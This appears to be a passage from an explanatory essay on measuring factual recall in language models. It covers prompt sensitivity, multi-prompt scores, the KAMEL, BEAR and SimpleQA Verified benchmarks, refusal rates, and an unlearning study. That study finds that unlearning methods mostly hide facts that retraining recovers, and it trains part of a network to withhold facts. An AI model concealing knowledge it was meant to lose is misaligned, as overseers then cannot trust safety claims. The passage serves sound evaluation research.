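### Why neither shared nor separate prompts are fair

Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because the same wording can help one model and hurt another. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models with about 5,000 reworded instructions for 39 tasks, mostly word puzzles and reasoning problems rather than factual recall. One task is to write a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. A tester who used only one of these words could badly misjudge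 the difference between the two models.

The prompts that come with a benchmark also bias its scores. Four OpenAI models scored higher with the original instruction than their estimated average across its paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the original instructions added 21 points on average.

If testers choose the best prompt for each model separately, the result depends on how hard they searched. A developer may try hundreds of prompts for a new model and only a few for its competitors. Luck can also raise the best score. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each instruction on 100 examples, and one set of tasks had about 240 instructions per task. Suppose all 240 were equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%. A score on 100 examples has a standard error of five points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 240 would score about 64% by chance. Mizrahi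 and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new examples.

Training a prompt for each model can also let the training facts supply answers, as happened with OptiPrompt. A fair comparison of models using their best prompts would give every model the same candidate prompts or training facts, the same amount of searching and a fresh set of test questions.

### Scores over many prompts

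Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing each model with many prompts and choosing a summary that suits the purpose. If $S_i$ is the score with prompt $i$ and there are $n$ prompts, their main summaries are

$$\text{MaxP} = \max_i S_i, \qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i.$$

Whether models are compared by their maximum or average score across prompts can change which one ranks first. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%. A model that scored 50% with every prompt would rank below both by maximum score but well above them by average.

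They also propose a combined score, $\text{MaxP} \times (1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP}))$, for products in which users write some of the prompts. Falcon gets 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32, while the steady model gets 0.50. The score rewards consistency, but it is hard to interpret because it isn't the accuracy of any particular prompt.

Testing hundreds of prompts in full takes a lot of computation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the whole range of scores from a small sample of answers. Its method, PromptEval, borrows from the statistics of school exams, where examiners account for the difficulty of each question to compare pupils who answered different ones.

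Suppose a tester has 100 prompts and 250 questions. A full test needs 25,000 answers, but PromptEval might use 500, the cost of two ordinary runs. It spreads them evenly, so that each prompt gets five questions and each question appears with two prompts. It then fits a model in which prompt $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$:

$$P(\text{prompt } i \text{ succeeds on question } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

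PromptEval estimates a prompt's score by adding its observed right answers to the predicted probabilities of a right answer on the questions it wasn't tried on, then dividing by the total number of questions. A plain average of five answers would be very noisy, and it would be too low for a prompt that happened to get five hard questions. The better versions of PromptEval also use the prompt's text, so that results from similar prompts contribute to its estimate.

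Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against full results for 15 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With 100 prompts, they could estimate the range accurately using only as many answers as two to four ordinary runs. Estimating the extremes of the range took more answers than estimating the middle.

In the full results, scores averaged over all subjects varied little between prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every prompt. Within a single subject, most models scored about ten points higher on average with their best prompt than with their worst. Maia Polo and colleagues found no set of prompts that consistently suited all the models, so a tester can't solve the fairness problem by finding a good shared prompt.

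PromptEval assumes that a better prompt raises the chance of a correct answer on every question. For factual recall this is often false. With BERT-base, an alternative prompt for "subclass of" corrected the answer for a submarine but made the answer for an edible mushroom wrong. PromptEval can still estimate each prompt's overall score, but it isn't designed to estimate how many facts the model would get right with at least one of the prompts.

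| Summary | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean or median over prompts | How well does the model do with a typical wording? |
| 5% quantile (only one prompt in 20 does worse) | How badly might it do for someone with no experience of prompting? |
| 95% quantile, or the best prompt checked on new questions | How well could a developer make it do by choosing a good prompt? |
| Any-prompt oracle, compared with guessing | For how many facts does at least one wording work? |

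A company choosing a model for one fixed task needs the third row, and the first row is better for a public ranking of general-purpose chatbots. The fourth row comes closest to showing what a model has stored, but only with a control for guessing.

### Changing the facts and the scoring

The later datasets KAMEL and BEAR changed the test to fix problems that no prompt could solve. LAMA accepts only one-token answers and usually only one answer per fact. KAMEL allows answers of any length, up to ten answers per question, and alternative names, such as "USA" for the United States. It covers 234 relations, with 200 test questions for each.

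The model receives solved examples that show how to list several answers. For the languages Natalie Portman speaks, KAMEL lists English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that replies "English; Spanish; French; Italian" gets three of its four answers right (75% precision) and finds three of the five listed languages (60% recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 67%.

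With ten examples per question, OPT-13B, an open model from 2022, scored 52.90% on LAMA and 17.62% on KAMEL. *KAMEL* also reports a score of 23.99% on its questions about the 40 relations that the two datasets share, so about 29 points of the 35-point drop remain when the kinds of relation are the same. KAMEL's subjects are often obscure, such as small municipalities, and its answers are longer and less common. The drop shows that LAMA's facts are a poor sample of Wikidata. It isn't evidence that OPT-13B knows less about LAMA's facts than LAMA suggested, because the model had the same weights in both tests.

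KAMEL also has an elicitation gap. OPT-13B scored 10.92% with one solved example and 17.62% with ten. Accepting alternative names accounts for another 1.5 points. Always giving the most common training answer scores 9.7%, so KAMEL shares LAMA's problem with common answers. OPT-13B scored highest on animal breed, at 93%, where most of the animals in the data are Thoroughbred racehorses.

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) removes that advantage by making every answer to a relation equally common. To work with both BERT and GPT-style models, it writes one complete sentence per possible answer for each fact and checks which sentence the model gives the highest probability. In the paper's example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" has a log-likelihood of −6.2, ahead of the same sentence with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) or Buenos Aires (−9.8), so the model passes.

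For a model that reads from left to right, the log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum over its tokens,

$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

BERT can't directly compute the probability of a whole sentence, so Wiland and colleagues hide the sentence's tokens one at a time and add up the log probabilities of the originals. When they included only the answer's tokens in the sum, as LAMA in effect does, scores dropped significantly. The full-sentence sum also reflects how well the other words fit the answer. A tester can thus create an elicitation gap without changing the prompt, by using more of the model's output probabilities.

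BEAR has 7,731 facts about fairly well-known subjects, with three prompts per relation and about 23 possible answers for most relations. Random choice scores 4.7%, while BERT-large scored 19.9%, RoBERTa-large 21.5% and Llama-2-13B 66.9%. BERT-large led RoBERTa-large by almost seven points in Cao and colleagues' tests on LAMA's facts, but scored slightly lower than it on BEAR. Wiland and colleagues suspect that LAMA favors models trained mainly on Wikipedia.

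A high BEAR score shows that a model can pick out the right answer from a list, which is easier than producing it. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, reports that models scoring over 94% on multiple-choice questions can fall below 25% when they have to complete a text themselves. Ranking every option also takes a lot of computation. In existing tests of this kind, the computation grows with the square of the number of candidate answers, which limits how large the tests can be (Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues, *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, 2026).

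### How SimpleQA Verified scores current models

SimpleQA Verified, the corrected version of OpenAI's SimpleQA, is a common test of recall in current models. It has 1,000 questions, each in one wording and with no answer options. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025, *SimpleQA Verified*) made it by removing near-duplicates, ambiguous questions and wrong answers from the original 4,326 questions, 119 of which were about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

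When questions were similar, selection for the revised test favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model knows half of what people ask about. The selection may also have put some models at a disadvantage. Average scores barely changed from the original test, but GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4.

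Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It ignores differences in phrasing and accepts a range for many numbers. When the question is how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the listed answer is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 counts. A reply that offers several candidates must settle on one, so a model can't pass by listing guesses. These rules largely prevent failures like BERT's zero for answering "Danish" instead of "Denmark". The grader's own prompt can still matter, although short factual answers leave less room for judgment than open-ended ones. When Maia Polo and colleagues reworded the instructions to a model that was judging open-ended replies from four others, 36% of the wordings changed the ranking of the four.

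Refusals are harder to handle. The table gives some of Haas and colleagues' results from September 2025, in percent.

| Model | Correct | Attempted | Correct when attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 99.3 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the "correct" and "correct when attempted" columns. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted, it simplifies to

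$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1 + a}.$$

Claude Opus 4 got far fewer questions right than GPT-4.1, but it declined to answer almost two thirds of them and was right more often when it did answer. Its score of 19.2% correct could reflect missing facts or a reluctance to guess, and F1 doesn't show which. F1 also rewards a fair amount of guessing, because under its formula one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F1. That threshold is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for Claude Opus 4.

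Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmark tests, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 it started adding an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Refusals fell from 15% on average to under 1%. It now reports simply the share of questions answered correctly and has retired its older scores. The new scores are better for comparing what models can recall, but they don't show whether a model would admit that it doesn't know something.

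Haas and colleagues ran each model with its standard settings and no search tools, so models that think by default could do so. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.8% right. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, its score was close to that with thinking on and about seven points lower with thinking off. The published scores therefore depend on both what a model stores and how well it recalls facts by thinking. With search tools, models get almost everything right, so those scores wouldn't measure what their weights store.

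Scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% right, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a different recall test, subtracts points for wrong answers, so its scores are not percentages of correct answers. They range from −100 to 100, and a model that is right and wrong equally often scores 0. Claude 4.1 Opus once led with 4.8, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

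### Claiming that a model lacks a fact

A low score shows that one way of asking failed to bring out the listed answers. Testers can rule out some explanations in advance by choosing the facts carefully. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires every answer in its recall test to have support in Wikipedia, so the models probably encountered the facts in training. If a model still fails, it may have failed to store the fact or to recall it.

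This distinction matters most in unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, often because the knowledge is dangerous. If the model then stops answering ordinary questions about the subject, we can't tell from those questions alone whether the training erased the facts or only taught the model not to produce them.

Deeb and Roger designed a test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the set and tested it on the remaining fifth.

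The test depends on the facts being independent. Knowing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 doesn't help to work out the year of an unrelated event. If unlearning had erased the held-out years, the model could only guess them, however well it relearned the others. If it gives them correctly after retraining, the information must have still been in the weights, and retraining must have undone a general suppression of it.

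OptiPrompt's training facts weren't independent of its test facts in this way. Deeb and Roger checked for such leaks using randomly generated names and birth years. When they retrained a model that had never learned any of these birth years, it got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right on multiple-choice questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

For three common unlearning methods, retraining restored the model's accuracy on facts from its original training to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Guessing slightly inflates this ratio. If the original model scored 80%, a model with no information would score 25% by guessing and appear to have recovered 31%. But 88% is far above that, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

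The result was different for the invented birth years, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training before the unlearning. For two of the three methods, recovery was below 35%, which could be little more than guessing. Facts that a model has learned recently and superficially may be easier to unlearn. A developer who tested a method only on such facts would overestimate how well it works on facts from the original training.

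A poor recovery also doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so relearning some facts might not recover the others. To test retraining against more selective hiding, they taught one half of a network's layers the invented birth years and then trained only the other half to withhold some of them. Accuracy on the withheld years fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Retraining recovered hidden facts in this case, but it may not work against every way of hiding them.

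### Reporting how hard the tester tried

A model that fails on one prompt might well succeed on a second, but if hundreds of prompts, solved examples and retraining all fail, it is much more plausible that the model lacks the fact. Readers can judge how much a failure shows only if the tester reports what was tried. Mizrahi and colleagues note that developers often leave out even the prompt, and give the reports on GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM and LLaMA as examples.

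Epoch AI's account of its new instruction is more useful. Epoch AI compared nine candidate instructions and the bare question on all 1,000 questions with 12 models, and it publishes the wording it chose along with refusal rates before and after the change. This shows that Epoch AI worked on refusals. But it doesn't describe testing different wordings of the questions themselves in a similar way, so a wrong answer in its results still comes from a single wording of the question.

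Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether an unlearning method is meant to remove information or to make it harder to access. The second kind may be good enough for some purposes, but its developer can claim only that particular attempts to retrieve the information failed, not that the model no longer contains it.

### A report on an imaginary model

Suppose a tester probes a hypothetical model on a set of facts like LAMA's and reports each result with the claim it supports.

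| What the tester did | Share correct | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Used the default prompts | 34% | With these prompts, the model gives the listed answer for 34% of the facts. |
| Tried 100 sets of prompts | 21% at the 5% quantile, 31% at the median, 42% at the 95% quantile | A typical wording gets about 31%, and a well-chosen one about 42%. |
| Trained prompts on other facts of the same relations | 52% | With trained prompts, the same weights produce the listed answer for 52% of the facts. |
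| Trained prompts in the same way for a network with random weights | 24% | The training facts are enough to get 24% right without any stored knowledge. |

The default prompts did slightly better than a typical wording, so anyone comparing this model with another should use each model's median score across wordings. The 18-point difference between the default and trained prompts is an elicitation gap, but it doesn't mean the model recalled 18% more facts, because the control shows that answers can come from the facts used to train the prompts.

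The trained prompts scored 28 points higher than the control, which is good evidence that the model's weights contributed to the score. As with OptiPrompt, though, the difference doesn't measure how many facts the model has stored.

The trained prompts missed 48% of the facts, though the default prompts may have elicited some of those. The tester should describe the facts that every prompt missed as "not elicited" and list the methods not yet tried, such as having the model generate reasoning before it answers or giving it the text that precedes the fact in Wikipedia.
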